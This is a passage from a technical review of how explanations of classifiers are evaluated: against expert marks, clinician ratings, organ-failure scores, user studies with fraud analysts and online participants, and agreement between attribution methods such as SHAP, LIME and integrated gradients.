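where $P$ is precision and $R$ is recall. Suppose a doctor marks 12 of the intensive-care patient's 432 cells, namely three vital signs in each of the last four hours. If 8 of these are among the explanation's top 20, precision is 0.40, recall is 0.67, $F_1$ is 0.50 and the overlap is 0.33.

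These values depend on where the researcher cuts off the ranking, but the AUC does not. It is the probability that a random marked cell has a higher attribution than a random unmarked one, so random attributions score 0.5. The area under the precision-recall curve also uses the whole ranking, but random attributions score roughly the share of cells that the expert marked, which is 0.03 for this patient. An area of 0.25 would therefore be a good result here, but it would be no better than chance if the doctor had marked a quarter of the record.

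Gumpfer and colleagues, who studied convolutional networks, used masks that experts had defined from cardiology guidelines. An attribution method can match such a mask for the wrong reason. It may favour the tall parts of a signal, and so agree with a cardiologist about any condition that shows in the QRS complex. The researchers tested two such conditions, left and right bundle branch block, and two that show in the low parts of the signal, where a method that only follows height would do badly. They also measured how closely attribution followed the signal's height.

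Even a perfect overlap does not show why the highlighted region matters. As *Signal or noise?* points out, a highlighted T wave could refer to its height, its shape or the QT interval, which ends with it. *Detecting and interpreting myocardial infarction using fully convolutional neural networks* (2018) reports a more specific match in two example recordings, but without masks or a numerical score, and two examples are too few to show how often such matches occur. In these recordings, the attributions were high where the signal showed the raised ST segment typical of an infarction, and they changed sign in a channel where the segment was not raised.

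The closest comparison for a recurrent network comes from *GCTRNet*, which examined MS-BLSTM, an LSTM-based network that detects premature ventricular contractions (heartbeats that start too early and in the wrong part of the heart). Cardiologists had marked every beat in the recordings, which came from a public database. With integrated gradients, 61% of the attribution fell within 0.15 seconds of the marked beat, 69% within 0.25 seconds and 73% within 0.30 seconds. The beat was always at 1.0 seconds, so the segments were probably two seconds long. If so, attribution spread evenly across a segment would give 15%, 25% and 30%.

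The cardiologists marked the beats long before anyone built the network, so they were effectively blinded to its output, and the averages cover a test set rather than selected cases. But the cardiologists recorded only each beat's location and type, not their evidence for the type. A map that ignored the network and always highlighted the centre would have scored 100%. The published ratios compare two networks and don't test a real explanation against a false one.

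Doctors also recognise a premature beat by the short gap after the previous one, and much of that gap lies outside the windows. The other network in the comparison had only 39%, 48% and 56% of its attribution near the beat. It may have used the timing more, so its lower percentages do not mean its explanations were worse.

### Fraud analysts and a familiar pattern

Bento and colleagues relied on experts' recognition instead of their marks. They report that fraud analysts, using TimeSHAP's explanations, confirmed that the GRU could detect the familiar sequence of enrolment, login and transaction. The evidence for this pattern is the account with 286 events, one of two the researchers selected as case studies. They do not report how many analysts took part or describe any blinding or control explanation.

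The attributions fit the pattern less well than the event types do. The enrolment contributed 0.48, the login 0.05 and the transaction 0.09, while a later transaction contributed 0.24. A detector that reacted mainly to a recent enrolment could produce similar numbers. The analysts could also have recognised the pattern without any explanation, because the three events are next to each other in the account's history. To test this, the researchers could have shown analysts the same history with the attributions moved to other events, and asked whether they found that explanation convincing too.

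The second account shows more clearly what experts can add. It had 47 events and a score of 0.57, of which 0.21 came from a single cell, the unusually large amount of the latest transaction. A feature describing the internet address also had a high attribution, although its value was common in the data. The researchers found that the address belonged to a cloud hosting provider, which domain experts confirmed was suspicious. Nobody could have learned this from the attribution alone. However, the researchers looked for a reason only after seeing the attribution, and a determined search might find something suspicious about many addresses.

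The client's age was a better test. Its average contribution was 0.09, about the same as the event type's. Bento and colleagues considered this consistent with domain knowledge, because older people are more often victims of fraud, but they also saw a possible sign of discrimination. A later audit found that the detector raised more false alarms for older clients. This finding is stronger evidence than the analysts' recognition of a familiar pattern, because the audit could have found no difference, although other features related to age could have caused the disparity. An auditor may also reject an attribution that a fraud analyst finds sensible, so the result depends on which expert is the reference.

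### True-or-false statements about heart disease

In *Disease Progression of Hypertrophic Cardiomyopathy*, Pičulin, Smole and colleagues (2022) turned explanations into statements that experts could accept or reject. Their six models predict how six measurements of a patient's heart disease will change over ten years. Five are random forests and one uses gradient-boosted trees, so none is recurrent, and all six predict numbers from a patient's records rather than classes. The researchers used SHAP to find the features that contributed most and wrote statements such as "The current value of parameter LA_d will cause a decrease in LA_d", where LA_d is the diameter of the left atrium.

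Thirteen experts, with an average of 16 years of experience, completed the questionnaire for ten patients. The table shows the average share of experts who agreed with the statements about each target.

| Target | Statements | Average agreement |
|---|---|---|
| NYHA class (how far symptoms limit the patient) | 4 | 0.73 |
| Left ventricle, diameter when full | 6 | 0.52 |
| Left ventricle, share of blood pumped out per beat | 5 | 0.49 |
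| Left atrium, volume | 4 | 0.48 |
| Left ventricle, diameter after contraction | 7 | 0.47 |
| Left atrium, diameter | 6 | 0.36 |

The experts were evidently not guessing, although their mean agreement over all 32 statements was about 0.50, as random guessing would produce. On five statements, at most about two of the 13 experts agreed, and guessing would produce so little agreement only about once in 90 statements. On others, 11 of the 13 agreed. The experts therefore shared opinions about many of the features, and these opinions contradicted the explanations about as often as they supported them.

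The paper doesn't report showing the experts false statements for comparison, such as the same sentences with "increase" and "decrease" swapped. Without that comparison, the 0.73 for NYHA class is hard to interpret. The four statements for NYHA class concerned age, atrial fibrillation and the diameter and volume of the left atrium, and a cardiologist might accept a reasonable-sounding claim about these whether or not the model used them. The paper also doesn't state whether the experts knew that a model had produced the statements, or how the researchers chose the ten patients.

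The wording is also a problem, because someone who reads that a value "will cause" a decrease has to judge whether this is true of the disease, whereas SHAP describes the model's prediction. If the model has learned a false relationship, an explanation that describes the model accurately will be wrong about the disease, and a good cardiologist should reject it.

The experts also predicted the changes themselves, on a scale from −3 to 3, and the models were more accurate than the average expert for five of the six targets. For NYHA class, the average error was 0.30 for the model and 0.84 for the experts. The experts were therefore not clearly the better authority on the disease. Pičulin and colleagues suggest that agreement may be low because the explanation is wrong, because it reflects a relationship that nobody has documented, or because the questions were too unlike normal medical practice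 to answer reliably, but the questionnaire does not show which.

### Clinicians' ratings of labels and summaries

Experts gave much more favourable answers when they rated finished explanations. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* asked four hospital clinicians, each with at least ten years of experience, to rate 30 labels that a language model had written for dictionary entries from a transformer that predicts death in hospital. The researchers drew the labels at random within groups. On a scale from 1 ("completely wrong") to 5 ("accurate and clinically meaningful"), the clinicians' average ratings were 4.07, 4.17, 4.20 and 4.40.

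High averages can hide disagreement about individual labels, which researchers usually measure with Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of items on which two raters agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each rating. Suppose two clinicians each call 90% of labels accurate. They would agree on $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 82\%$ by chance, so if they agree on 85%, kappa is only 0.17. For the 30 labels, the researchers used a version of kappa that gives large disagreements more weight, and found values between 0.11 and 0.47 for pairs of clinicians. The clinicians liked the labels overall but often differed on which ones were good. At least one clinician gave six labels a rating of 2, often because a label named a specific cause that the variables could not establish, such as a heart problem behind a state of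 shock.

Each clinician saw an entry's three main variables, its association with death and up to ten example patients, much the same information that the language model had used. The ratings therefore measure how well a label summarises that information, not whether the network uses the entry as described. A label can also omit information that does not fit. One entry, labelled as severe metabolic acidosis, combined two measures of blood acidity with a type of insulin. The researchers acknowledge that the insulin may simply reflect that some of the patients had diabetes.

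The researchers report no control labels, although they could have used labels from another of their experiments. They also trained an ordinary sparse autoencoder, without the time windows and short lists of variables. Its ten strongest entries were active in every patient, yet the language model still wrote specific labels for them. For one patient, these labels included both stable vital signs and low blood pressure requiring drugs. If the clinicians had also rated such labels, we could tell whether a score of 4.2 indicates a meaningful entry or could equally be given to a fluent description of an arbitrary one.

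A second test did include a comparison. The same clinicians read two written explanations for each of 50 patients, 25 chosen at random from those at high predicted risk and 25 from those at low predicted risk. A language model had written one explanation from the dictionary entries and the other from the 75 cells that integrated gradients ranked highest. The clinicians judged clinical reasoning and usefulness without knowing which explanation came from which source. They then saw the sources and judged faithfulness. Faithfulness here meant how accurately an explanation reported its source, so these ratings did not measure how accurately the source described the network.

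| Question | Majority preferred dictionary | Majority preferred integrated gradients | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better clinical concepts | 39 | 4 | 7 |
| More useful for next steps | 23 | 9 | 18 |
| More faithful to its source | 4 | 4 | 42 |

The clear preference on the first question seems to come mostly from the wording. The researchers repeated this comparison with a second language model as the judge, which had preferred the dictionary by 33 to 15, with 2 ties. Removing the labels but keeping the variables, times and weights changed the result to 24 to 23, with 3 ties. When the language model first summarised the integrated gradients cells into clinical concepts, integrated gradients won by 39 to 11. Both writers also had the patient's full record, so they could write a convincing medical account from almost any list of important readings.

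Agreement among the clinicians was again low. Fleiss' kappa, which applies the same principle to more than two raters, was 0.04 for clinical concepts, 0.18 for usefulness and −0.06 for faithfulness. This is partly because one clinician called 45 of the 50 pairs equally faithful while another never declared a tie. The paper argues that the overall preferences are still informative. That is reasonable for the first question, where all four clinicians preferred the dictionary more often than integrated gradients, but the votes on faithfulness provide almost no evidence either way.

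### An organ-failure score in place of the expert

Expert time is expensive, so *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* also used SOFA, an established score for organ failure, as an approximate reference. SOFA grades six organ systems from 0 (normal) to 4 (severe failure). The researchers divided each grade by 4 to get a severity, which they assigned to the readings that determined the grade. For example, a creatinine level of 2.4 mg/dL gets a grade of 2 and a severity of 0.5. They calculated how well each method's attributions separated readings with a severity above 0 from the rest.

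This procedure avoids the problems of blinding and hand-picked examples because it applies the same rules to every patient. Averaged over three prediction tasks and two databases, the dictionary's AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.61 across the five networks, compared with 0.50 for the random attributions that the researchers included as a control. The match was better than chance but weak. The calculation also ignores severity, since a creatinine level of 1.3 counts as much as one of 6.

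The dictionary's AUC varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. With one transformer design, it was 0.76 for predicting death in the older database, but 0.31 for predicting a stay of more than seven days in the newer one. An AUC below 0.5 means that normal readings tended to get higher attributions than abnormal ones.

An explanation that marks normal readings may describe the network correctly. About 86% of the patients survived, and a network can predict survival because a patient is fully conscious and has stable blood pressure. The dictionary contains entries for normal temperature and stable circulation. SOFA gives these readings a severity of 0, so a faithful explanation of a low predicted risk can score badly. SOFA also gives an explanation no credit for marking heart rate, temperature or lactate, which are not part of the score. Agreement with SOFA does not seem necessary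 for clinical plausibility when patients are recovering, although the researchers call it necessary but not sufficient.

The same experiments show that the method closest to the clinical reference does not always do best when researchers alter the input. On a transformer with additional pretraining, WinIT matched SOFA better than the dictionary did, with an AUC of 0.61 against 0.59. But the dictionary did better in the deletion test on that network, scoring 0.076 against WinIT's 0.030.

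## The view that explanations should be judged by what people can do with them

Supporters of this view hold that an explanation exists to help someone predict what a classifier will do, correct its errors or decide when to act on its output. They therefore argue that researchers should measure how well people do these tasks with and without the explanation. In their view, an expert's approval or a computed score cannot replace that measurement, because a doctor can agree with an explanation and still make the same decision as before, and an explanation with an excellent deletion score can be impossible to use.

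Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, give the view a formal basis. In their medical example, a physician decides whether to perform a biopsy. A biopsy is worth 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not, and skipping it is worth a fixed amount in between, such as 0.5. The behavioural value of an explanation is

$$\Delta = B - B_{\neg E}$$

where $B$ is the average value of people's decisions with the explanation, and $B_{\neg E}$ is the average when they see everything except the explanation.

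Guo and colleagues also prove that this difference would be zero for an ideal decision-maker who has the input and knows exactly how it relates to the disease. The explanation is calculated from the input and the prediction, so it contains no further information about the patient. It can help only because real people overlook information or weigh it badly, and it is hard to measure how much it helps them without an experiment.

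### Predicting a simulated classifier

Most computed scores rest on the assumption that more correct explanations help people understand a classifier better. Baer and colleagues tested this assumption in a 2026 user study with 200 online participants, who all had at least a bachelor's degree. The participants performed forward simulation on artificial time series.

Each curve had 200 time steps and consisted of a random walk plus a peak (class A) or a valley (class B) that lasted 30 steps. The random walk had peaks and valleys of similar size, so the added one was hard to spot. A heatmap showed where it was, but not whether it was a peak or a valley. Participants had to look at the curve there and predict which class "the AI" would choose. They learned the AI's answer after each of 20 training curves, but not after the 20 test curves.

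The researchers assigned the classes with the rule rather than a trained network, so they knew the correct explanation and could control how wrong each heatmap was. One group saw fully correct heatmaps. For the other three groups, the researchers shifted the highlighted region so that 85%, 70% or 55% of it overlapped with the real peak or valley.

| Correctness of the heatmaps | Participants | Mean accuracy on test curves | Named the correct rule |
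|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Accuracy was 14.6 percentage points lower at 70% heatmap correctness than with fully correct heatmaps, and 16.5 points lower at 55%. It did not drop significantly between 70% and 55%, and the researchers could rule out a drop of 10 points or more. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7.

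Baer and colleagues interpret this pattern as a threshold between 100% and 70%. However, the group at 70% was already close to guessing, so its accuracy could not fall much further. The results show that a moderate error can make an explanation nearly useless for this task, but they are weaker evidence of how small an error must be for people to tolerate it.

The averages also don't show how much participants differed. With fully correct heatmaps, 23 of the 51 participants correctly predicted the AI's output on at least 16 of the 20 test curves, while many others stayed near chance. With heatmaps that were 70% or 55% correct, nobody got more than 15 right. The less correct heatmaps mainly reduced the number of people who learned to predict the AI, rather than making everyone slightly worse.

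Some participants predicted well but could not describe the rule. Of the 23 best participants in the fully correct group, 12 named the peaks and valleys, 9 described a wrong pattern and 2 reported no pattern. These last 11 may have learned to use the heatmap without understanding the AI, or they may have found the rule hard to put into words.

Participants' own ratings were a poor substitute for the test. Ratings correlated with accuracy at 0.28 to 0.43 when the heatmaps were fully correct, but most correlations in the other groups were close to zero. At 55% correctness, 37% of participants still agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% at full correctness. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, also found that ratings did not seem to predict which explanations helped people in simulation tests with text and tables.

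All four groups saw a heatmap, so the experiment can't show whether a poor explanation is worse than none. The AI also followed the true rule every time, which a real network may not do. Baer and colleagues suggest varying the AI's correctness and the explanation's correctness separately in a future study.

### Debugging recurrent text classifiers

In DeepSeer's user study, Wang and colleagues had 28 graduate students with at least basic knowledge of machine learning examine real recurrent networks. Half used DeepSeer, which shows a network's hidden states as a state diagram, and half used LIME. Each student examined one of two GRUs, one that detected insincere questions on Quora and one that sorted news articles into four topics.

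The students first had 30 minutes to explore the network and describe its behaviour, its flaws and possible improvements. The DeepSeer group produced 53 correct insights and the LIME group 21. The students then had 10 minutes to explain why the network had misclassified five texts. DeepSeer users gave a reasonable explanation for 4.3 of the five on average, and LIME users for 1.9. LIME users also wrongly blamed more words for the errors, 3.5 per person compared with 0.9 for DeepSeer users.

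One DeepSeer user noticed that the word "football" correctly moved the network towards "sports", but that "UK" then moved it into a state associated with world news, where it got stuck. LIME gives each word a single score, so it cannot show this sequence.

The grading probably favoured DeepSeer. Two of its developers decided what had caused each error by inspecting the hidden states and the training data, and compared the students' answers with their own. Only DeepSeer users could see a summary of those hidden states. The LIME group could search and filter the data but had no global explanation, so the study compares a complete debugging system with a local method.

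The study also cannot show which part of DeepSeer helped. All 14 users found it useful to see the network's prediction after each word, while 11 found the state diagram useful. Showing these predictions only requires applying the output layer at every step, without grouping states. A third group given LIME and these predictions would have shown how much the diagram adds. The students did not retrain the networks, so the study measured how well they diagnosed errors, not whether they could fix them.

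### Fraud analysts deciding real cases

Application-grounded studies go further by having experts do their normal work. In *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), Jesus, Bento and colleagues asked three professional fraud analysts to accept or decline past purchases from an online retailer. The retailer's model was a random forest, not a recurrent network, and most of the cases came from the score range where it was least certain.

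With only the transaction data, the analysts decided 62% of cases correctly. When they also saw the model's score, accuracy fell to 51%. Half of the selected cases were fraudulent, so this was about the same as guessing. Adding an explanation from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter (a method for tree-based models) raised accuracy to between 57% and 60%. This gain was not statistically significant, and the analysts still did worse than with the data alone.

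In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment with the same analysts and made it more realistic. They kept the actual fraud rate of 15%, let the analysts refer doubtful cases to a senior colleague, and used 500 transactions per condition. They also added two controls, one showing randomly chosen features and the other showing irrelevant ones, such as the last two digits of an internet address.

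The main measure was lost revenue as a share of what perfect decisions would have earned. With the chosen weights, approving a fraudulent $100 purchase costs $300, while blocking a legitimate one costs $80 in lost sales.

| What the analysts saw | Revenue lost | Accuracy | Average time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5% | 76.6% | 79.2 |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 51.3 |
| With SHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 67.3 |
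| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 80.9% | 65.6 |
| With LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 57.7 |
| With random features | 9.0% | 82.7% | 56.3 |
| With irrelevant features | 9.7% | 81.2% | 62.2 |

Accuracy is a misleading measure here. Someone who approved every purchase would be right 85% of the time, more often than the analysts in any condition, but would lose about 13% of the revenue if fraudulent and legitimate purchases were equally large.

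None of the three explanation methods significantly reduced losses compared with the score alone, and SHAP and TreeInterpreter made the analysts significantly slower. Even so, the analysts felt more confident, and were sure of their decision in 36% of cases with LIME, compared with 24% with the score alone. They were less confident with the random and irrelevant features, so they evidently noticed that these explanations were poor, but their decisions were about as good as with the real ones.

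The order of the conditions may have affected this comparison. The analysts saw SHAP first among the explanations and the controls last, and they may have learned to ignore explanations by the time they reached the controls. The study also had only three analysts, although they were all the fraud analysts the partner organisation employed. The study is good evidence against a large benefit from these explanations in this job, but a recurrent detector might offer more to explain. TimeSHAP can point to an old event that an analyst might miss in a long account history, and neither experiment tested this kind of help.

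The lack of improvement is not unusual. Guo and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 370 studies of AI-assisted decisions. About half of the studies provided explanations, and the meta-analysis found that these did not significantly improve decision quality.

### Better performance with an unfaithful explanation

Jacovi and Goldberg's example of helpful but unfaithful highlights was imaginary, but an experiment has produced a similar result. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2018) asked people to identify fake hotel reviews with the help of a linear classifier. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that heatmaps over the words raised accuracy by 10 percentage points, while heatmaps that highlighted random words raised it by 7. The confidence intervals overlapped (7 to 13 points and 3 to 10).

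A likely reason is that highlighting of any kind made people more willing to follow the classifier. This improves their decisions when the classifier is more accurate than they are, and participants were poor at spotting fake reviews on their own. An experiment with an accurate classifier would not reveal the harm highlighting would do if the classifier were less accurate than the people using it.

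User performance can be evidence of faithfulness in some tasks, although Jacovi and Goldberg call it "unrelated to faithfulness". Baer and colleagues' participants did not see the AI's answer during the test and had no knowledge of the subject, so they had to rely on the heatmap, and incorrect heatmaps reduced their accuracy. If people can see the prediction and simply follow it, as in the hotel study, their performance is much weaker evidence of faithfulness. A control with random explanations shows how much of a gain comes from following the prediction.

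Comparisons with such a control do not always show a clear difference. *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (2020) compared integrated gradients for an image model with faulty and random explanations, and concluded that visual explanations of this kind were of limited use to people working with the model.

### Dependence on the task and the display

An explanation that is useful for one task may be useless for another. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2019), in *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*, tested nine methods on convolutional networks with three tasks:

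- choosing the better of two networks after seeing the explanations of both
- guessing a network's prediction from the highlighted text alone
- guessing the true class of a text when the network was uncertain, from its prediction and the evidence for and against it

The table gives average scores for networks that classified scientific abstracts as computer science, mathematics or physics. A confident answer scored 1 if correct and −1 if wrong, and a hesitant answer scored 0.5 or −0.5. Phrases are two to four words long.

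| Explanation | Choosing the better network | Guessing the prediction | Guessing the true class |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, words | 0.03 | 0.70 | −0.02 |
| LRP, words | −0.03 | 0.26 | −0.06 |
| LRP, phrases | 0.12 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Random words | −0.11 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Random phrases | −0.12 | 0.29 | 0.02 |

LIME was by far the best method for guessing the prediction, but it did not help with uncertain cases, where LRP with phrases did best. LRP also scored much higher when it showed phrases instead of single words, and random phrases did slightly better than the words LRP ranked highest. Such a study therefore tests how the explanations are displayed as well as the attributions. On a second dataset of product reviews, no method was significantly better than random highlighting at revealing the weaker network.

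Explanations also do better on the guessing task when they highlight words that people associate with the class. If a network recognises posts about electronics by the surname "Kolstad", most people won't be able to guess the prediction from an explanation that correctly highlights the name.

Even a good explanation cannot help if people already do the task well. Guo and colleagues reanalysed a second experiment, in which participants judged whether product reviews were positive or negative. The effect of the explanations ranged from a loss of 2 percentage points to a gain of 1. This result could have been predicted, because the explanations contained almost no useful information that participants were not already using. Guo and colleagues recommend first testing people without explanations to see whether there is anything to gain.

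### The cost of asking people

The cost of a study with people depends on who is needed. Baer and colleagues paid 200 participants £3 each, or £600 in total. Experts are harder to find, as the fraud studies show.

The survey by Suh and colleagues found human studies in only 128 of 18,254 papers (0.7%). Of the 18,254, 253 mentioned tests, feedback or interviews with people in the title or abstract. Three reviewers read each of these, excluded 16 as off topic and found no human evaluation in another 109.

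The search terms included "user evaluation" and "human experiment", but not "user study", which the DeepSeer paper uses in its abstract. Suh and colleagues point out that even if they had missed nine in ten studies, the share would still be only 7%.

Many of the 128 studies were also weak. Thirteen did not report the number of participants, and some had only two or three experts. Many used students instead of the pilots, doctors or security specialists for whom the explanations were intended. Some only asked participants whether they found a method explainable, or compared the method with an obviously worse alternative.

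Some researchers replace people with a second model to reduce the cost. *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (2024) trains one model to predict another's outputs with the explanations and one to do so without them. The difference in accuracy is the explanation's score:

$$\text{Sim} = \text{accuracy with explanations} - \text{accuracy without explanations}$$

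If the simulator is right 85% of the time with explanations and 80% without them, the score is 0.05.

A large language model needs no such training, but *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that it can make predictions without using the explanation. For example, a language model that can judge film reviews can often predict a sentiment classifier's output from the review alone. The score may then be close to zero even if the explanation would have helped a person.

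## Whether methods agree with each other and experts agree among themselves

When a hospital checks an explanation against a doctor's opinion, the result can depend on which explanation method and which doctor it chose. The hospital explained the intensive-care patient's predicted risk of 0.86 with SHAP, but it could have used LIME or integrated gradients, which might have ranked the readings differently. Another doctor might also have marked different readings as important.

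### Measuring agreement between two methods

Researchers usually compare two attribution methods by how they rank the same inputs. One common measure is Spearman's rank correlation:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of inputs, and $d_i$ is the difference between the ranks that the two methods give input $i$. The correlation is 1 if the rankings are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Kendall's $\tau$, which has the same range, is the share of input pairs that both methods put in the same order, minus the share that they put in opposite orders.

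Top-ten overlap compares only the ten highest-ranked features from each method. Like the overlap with an expert's marks, it is the number of shared features divided by the number that appear on at least one list, so two methods that share five of their top ten features have an overlap of 5/15, or 0.33.

Rank correlation and top-ten overlap can give opposite results. Suppose two methods rank 110 features, agree exactly on the first ten and order the other 100 at random. Their overlap is 1, but their rank correlation is about 0.25. If the second method instead swaps the first ten features with the next ten and keeps the rest in the same order, the correlation is 0.99 and the overlap is 0. The overlap matters more to someone who can act on only a few features.

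### Five methods on the same student networks

Swamy, Krco and colleagues (2022) compared explanation methods on recurrent classifiers in *Evaluating the Explainers*. For each of five online courses, they trained a bidirectional LSTM to predict whether a student would pass. The inputs were 42 weekly features, such as the time spent on quizzes and the delay before watching a lecture. All five networks had a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for passing and failing students) above 90%.

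The researchers then used five methods to explain the predictions for 100 students per course. Besides LIME and KernelSHAP, they used PermutationSHAP, which estimates Shapley values by adding features in random orders. The other two, DiCE and CEM, generate altered versions of a student's record. DiCE searches for small changes that would reverse the prediction, and CEM searches for what must stay absent for the prediction to stay the same.

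The two SHAP methods gave similar results, as expected, and DiCE was fairly close to them. CEM and especially LIME differed from the rest. For one course on signal processing, the five methods' top-five lists included 13 different features between them. LIME placed all the importance on the second half of that course, while CEM also picked out behaviour in the first week. When Swamy and colleagues plotted the importance scores for all methods and courses together, the points clustered by method rather than by course, so the choice of method affected the scores more than the choice of network and students did.

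Part of this difference arises because LIME gave weight to only a few features, and a ranking in which most features tie at zero cannot correlate strongly with a complete one. These comparisons also miss some of the disagreement because the researchers ignored the signs of the SHAP and LIME scores. In *Trusting the Explainers*, a follow-up with nine courses, Swamy, Du and colleagues (2023) found that the signs can conflict. In two of the courses, the number of different quiz problems a student had attempted counted as evidence for failing under SHAP, but as neutral or as evidence for passing under LIME, so an educator's conclusion would depend on the method used.

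To find out which methods were right, the 2022 study used the signal-processing instructor's map of which weeks of the course build on which. Week 5 requires the material of weeks 3 and 4, and week 9 requires that of weeks 5 and 6. The researchers trained new networks to predict whether a student would do better than average on the assignment in week 5 or week 9, then checked whether LIME, PermutationSHAP and CEM marked behaviour in the prerequisite weeks as important.

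For week 5, all three methods gave high scores to quiz behaviour in week 4. But week 4 also comes immediately before week 5, so a network that relied on recent behaviour would produce the same result. Week 9 is a better test because its prerequisites are further back. For week 9, LIME marked weeks 7 to 9 and missed the prerequisites. PermutationSHAP gave somewhat higher scores to week 6, but its highest scores were for weeks 8 and 9. CEM gave a medium score to one video feature in weeks 5 and 6 and otherwise marked week 9.

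This does not show that LIME was the least faithful. Swamy and colleagues acknowledge that the networks may not have used the prerequisites, because the features record what students did, not how well they did it. If the network for week 9 used only recent behaviour, LIME described it correctly. The course map describes how students ought to learn, so matching it is evidence that an explanation is plausible.

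### Twelve methods on electrocardiograms

In *Signal or noise?*, published in March 2026, cardiology researchers in Utrecht compared 12 attribution methods on 90 networks, which were convolutional rather than recurrent. For each of nine diagnoses, such as atrial fibrillation, they trained ten networks that differed only in their random starting weights. They had 873,710 electrocardiograms from 192,257 patients and used nearly all of the recordings for training, leaving a test set of 1,351 recordings from 250 patients. The average AUC was above 0.95 for every diagnosis, so poor classifiers cannot explain the results.

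The researchers smoothed the attribution maps and correlated them point by point. Methods with similar mathematics tended to agree. The plain gradient agreed well with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. Among the methods that compare the input with a baseline, such as integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, correlations ranged from 0.34 to 0.96. Gradient times input resembled this group more than it resembled the plain gradient, because multiplying by the signal shifts attribution towards the tall parts of the heartbeat. Methods based on the network's internal activations mostly correlated below 0.10, even with each other. Correlations between the groups were all low.

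The researchers also tested how much the maps change when the same network is retrained from another random start. They applied each method to the ten networks for each diagnosis and compared its maps for the same recordings. The mean correlation was between 0.41 and 0.65 for most methods, with a low of 0.29 for Guided GradCAM, an activation-based method, and a high of 0.82 for SmoothGrad. So a cardiologist could see a noticeably different map after routine retraining, even though the new network was as accurate as the old one.

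The researchers regard this as a weakness of the methods and cite implementation invariance, the principle that two networks with the same output for every input should get the same attributions. But two equally accurate networks can give different outputs for some inputs. If one detects atrial fibrillation mainly from a missing P wave and the other from irregular small waves along the baseline of the signal, faithful maps should differ. To test whether the maps differ for this reason, one could run a deletion test on one network with the other network's map. If that map worked as well as the network's own, the difference between the maps would probably be noise.

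A method can also be consistent for the wrong reason. If its maps only traced the heartbeat, they would be identical for all ten networks. SmoothGrad, the most consistent method, may have partly traced the heartbeat. When the researchers replaced one atrial fibrillation network's weights with random numbers, the correlation between the old and new maps fell to nearly zero for most methods, but not for SmoothGrad, the plain gradient or guided backpropagation.

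Yet SmoothGrad also did best in the deletion test. The researchers altered the 30% of each recording that a method ranked highest, in steps of 1%. The AUC fell to about 0.50, or chance level, for SmoothGrad, and to about 0.65 for DeepLiftSHAP, gradient times input and the plain gradient. Most other methods ended near 0.75 and GradCAM at 0.92. The researchers report no random ranking, so it is unclear whether the methods that ended near 0.75 did better than one. The test does show that the differences between the maps matter, because the networks depended much more on the parts of the signal that some maps marked than on the parts that others marked.

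The comparison of five LSTMs for patients coming off mechanical ventilation suggests that rankings of whole variables may be more stable than maps of single points. It covered only which variables mattered, not when they mattered.

### Agreement as a test of an explanation

Krishna and colleagues called the conflict between methods the disagreement problem. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2022) reports that Krishna's group found considerable disagreement on tables, text and images, and found that it constantly frustrated practitioners.

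Some researchers have used agreement between methods to judge new ones. Jain and Wallace argued in 2019 that attention weights, which set how strongly a network draws on each position in a text, are not explanations. Their evidence was that the weights correlated only weakly with gradient times input and with occlusion. Later papers presented higher correlations as a sign that their own attention weights were more faithful.

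Neely and colleagues tested whether established methods agree well enough to serve as a standard. They trained a bidirectional LSTM and a transformer on two collections of film reviews and three collections of text pairs, where the task was, for example, to decide whether one sentence implied the other. The table gives the range of Kendall's $\tau$ across the collections. Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP are fast approximations of SHAP based on integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, respectively.

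| Methods compared | LSTM, reviews | LSTM, text pairs | Transformer, reviews | Transformer, text pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients and Grad-SHAP | 0.94–0.97 | 0.65–0.81 | 0.50–0.55 | 0.39–0.48 |
| Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT | 0.73–0.87 | 0.25–0.50 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.06–0.22 |
| Integrated gradients and LIME | 0.50–0.65 | 0.21–0.33 | 0.11–0.29 | 0.14–0.18 |
| Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP | 0.70–0.81 | 0.22–0.40 | 0.04–0.11 | 0.05–0.18 |
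| Integrated gradients and attention | 0.11–0.22 | 0.01–0.26 | 0.05–0.18 | 0.06–0.19 |

On the LSTM that classified reviews, the attribution methods agreed fairly well with each other, and attention was the outlier. On the transformer, attention was no more of an outlier than LIME or DeepLIFT. The methods therefore disagree less on recurrent classifiers with a simple task than the transformer results alone would suggest, but they disagree again when the LSTM has to compare two texts.

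Low values of $\tau$ can exaggerate the disagreement, because the measure gives the order of unimportant words as much weight as the order of important ones. For the sentence "technically, the film is about as interesting as an insurance commercial", nearly all the methods highlighted "technically" and the maps look similar at first glance, but the average $\tau$ was only 0.01. Comparing only the top few words avoids this problem, but the result then depends on how many words are compared. Krishna and colleagues found widespread disagreement whether they fixed that number or let it vary with the length of the text.

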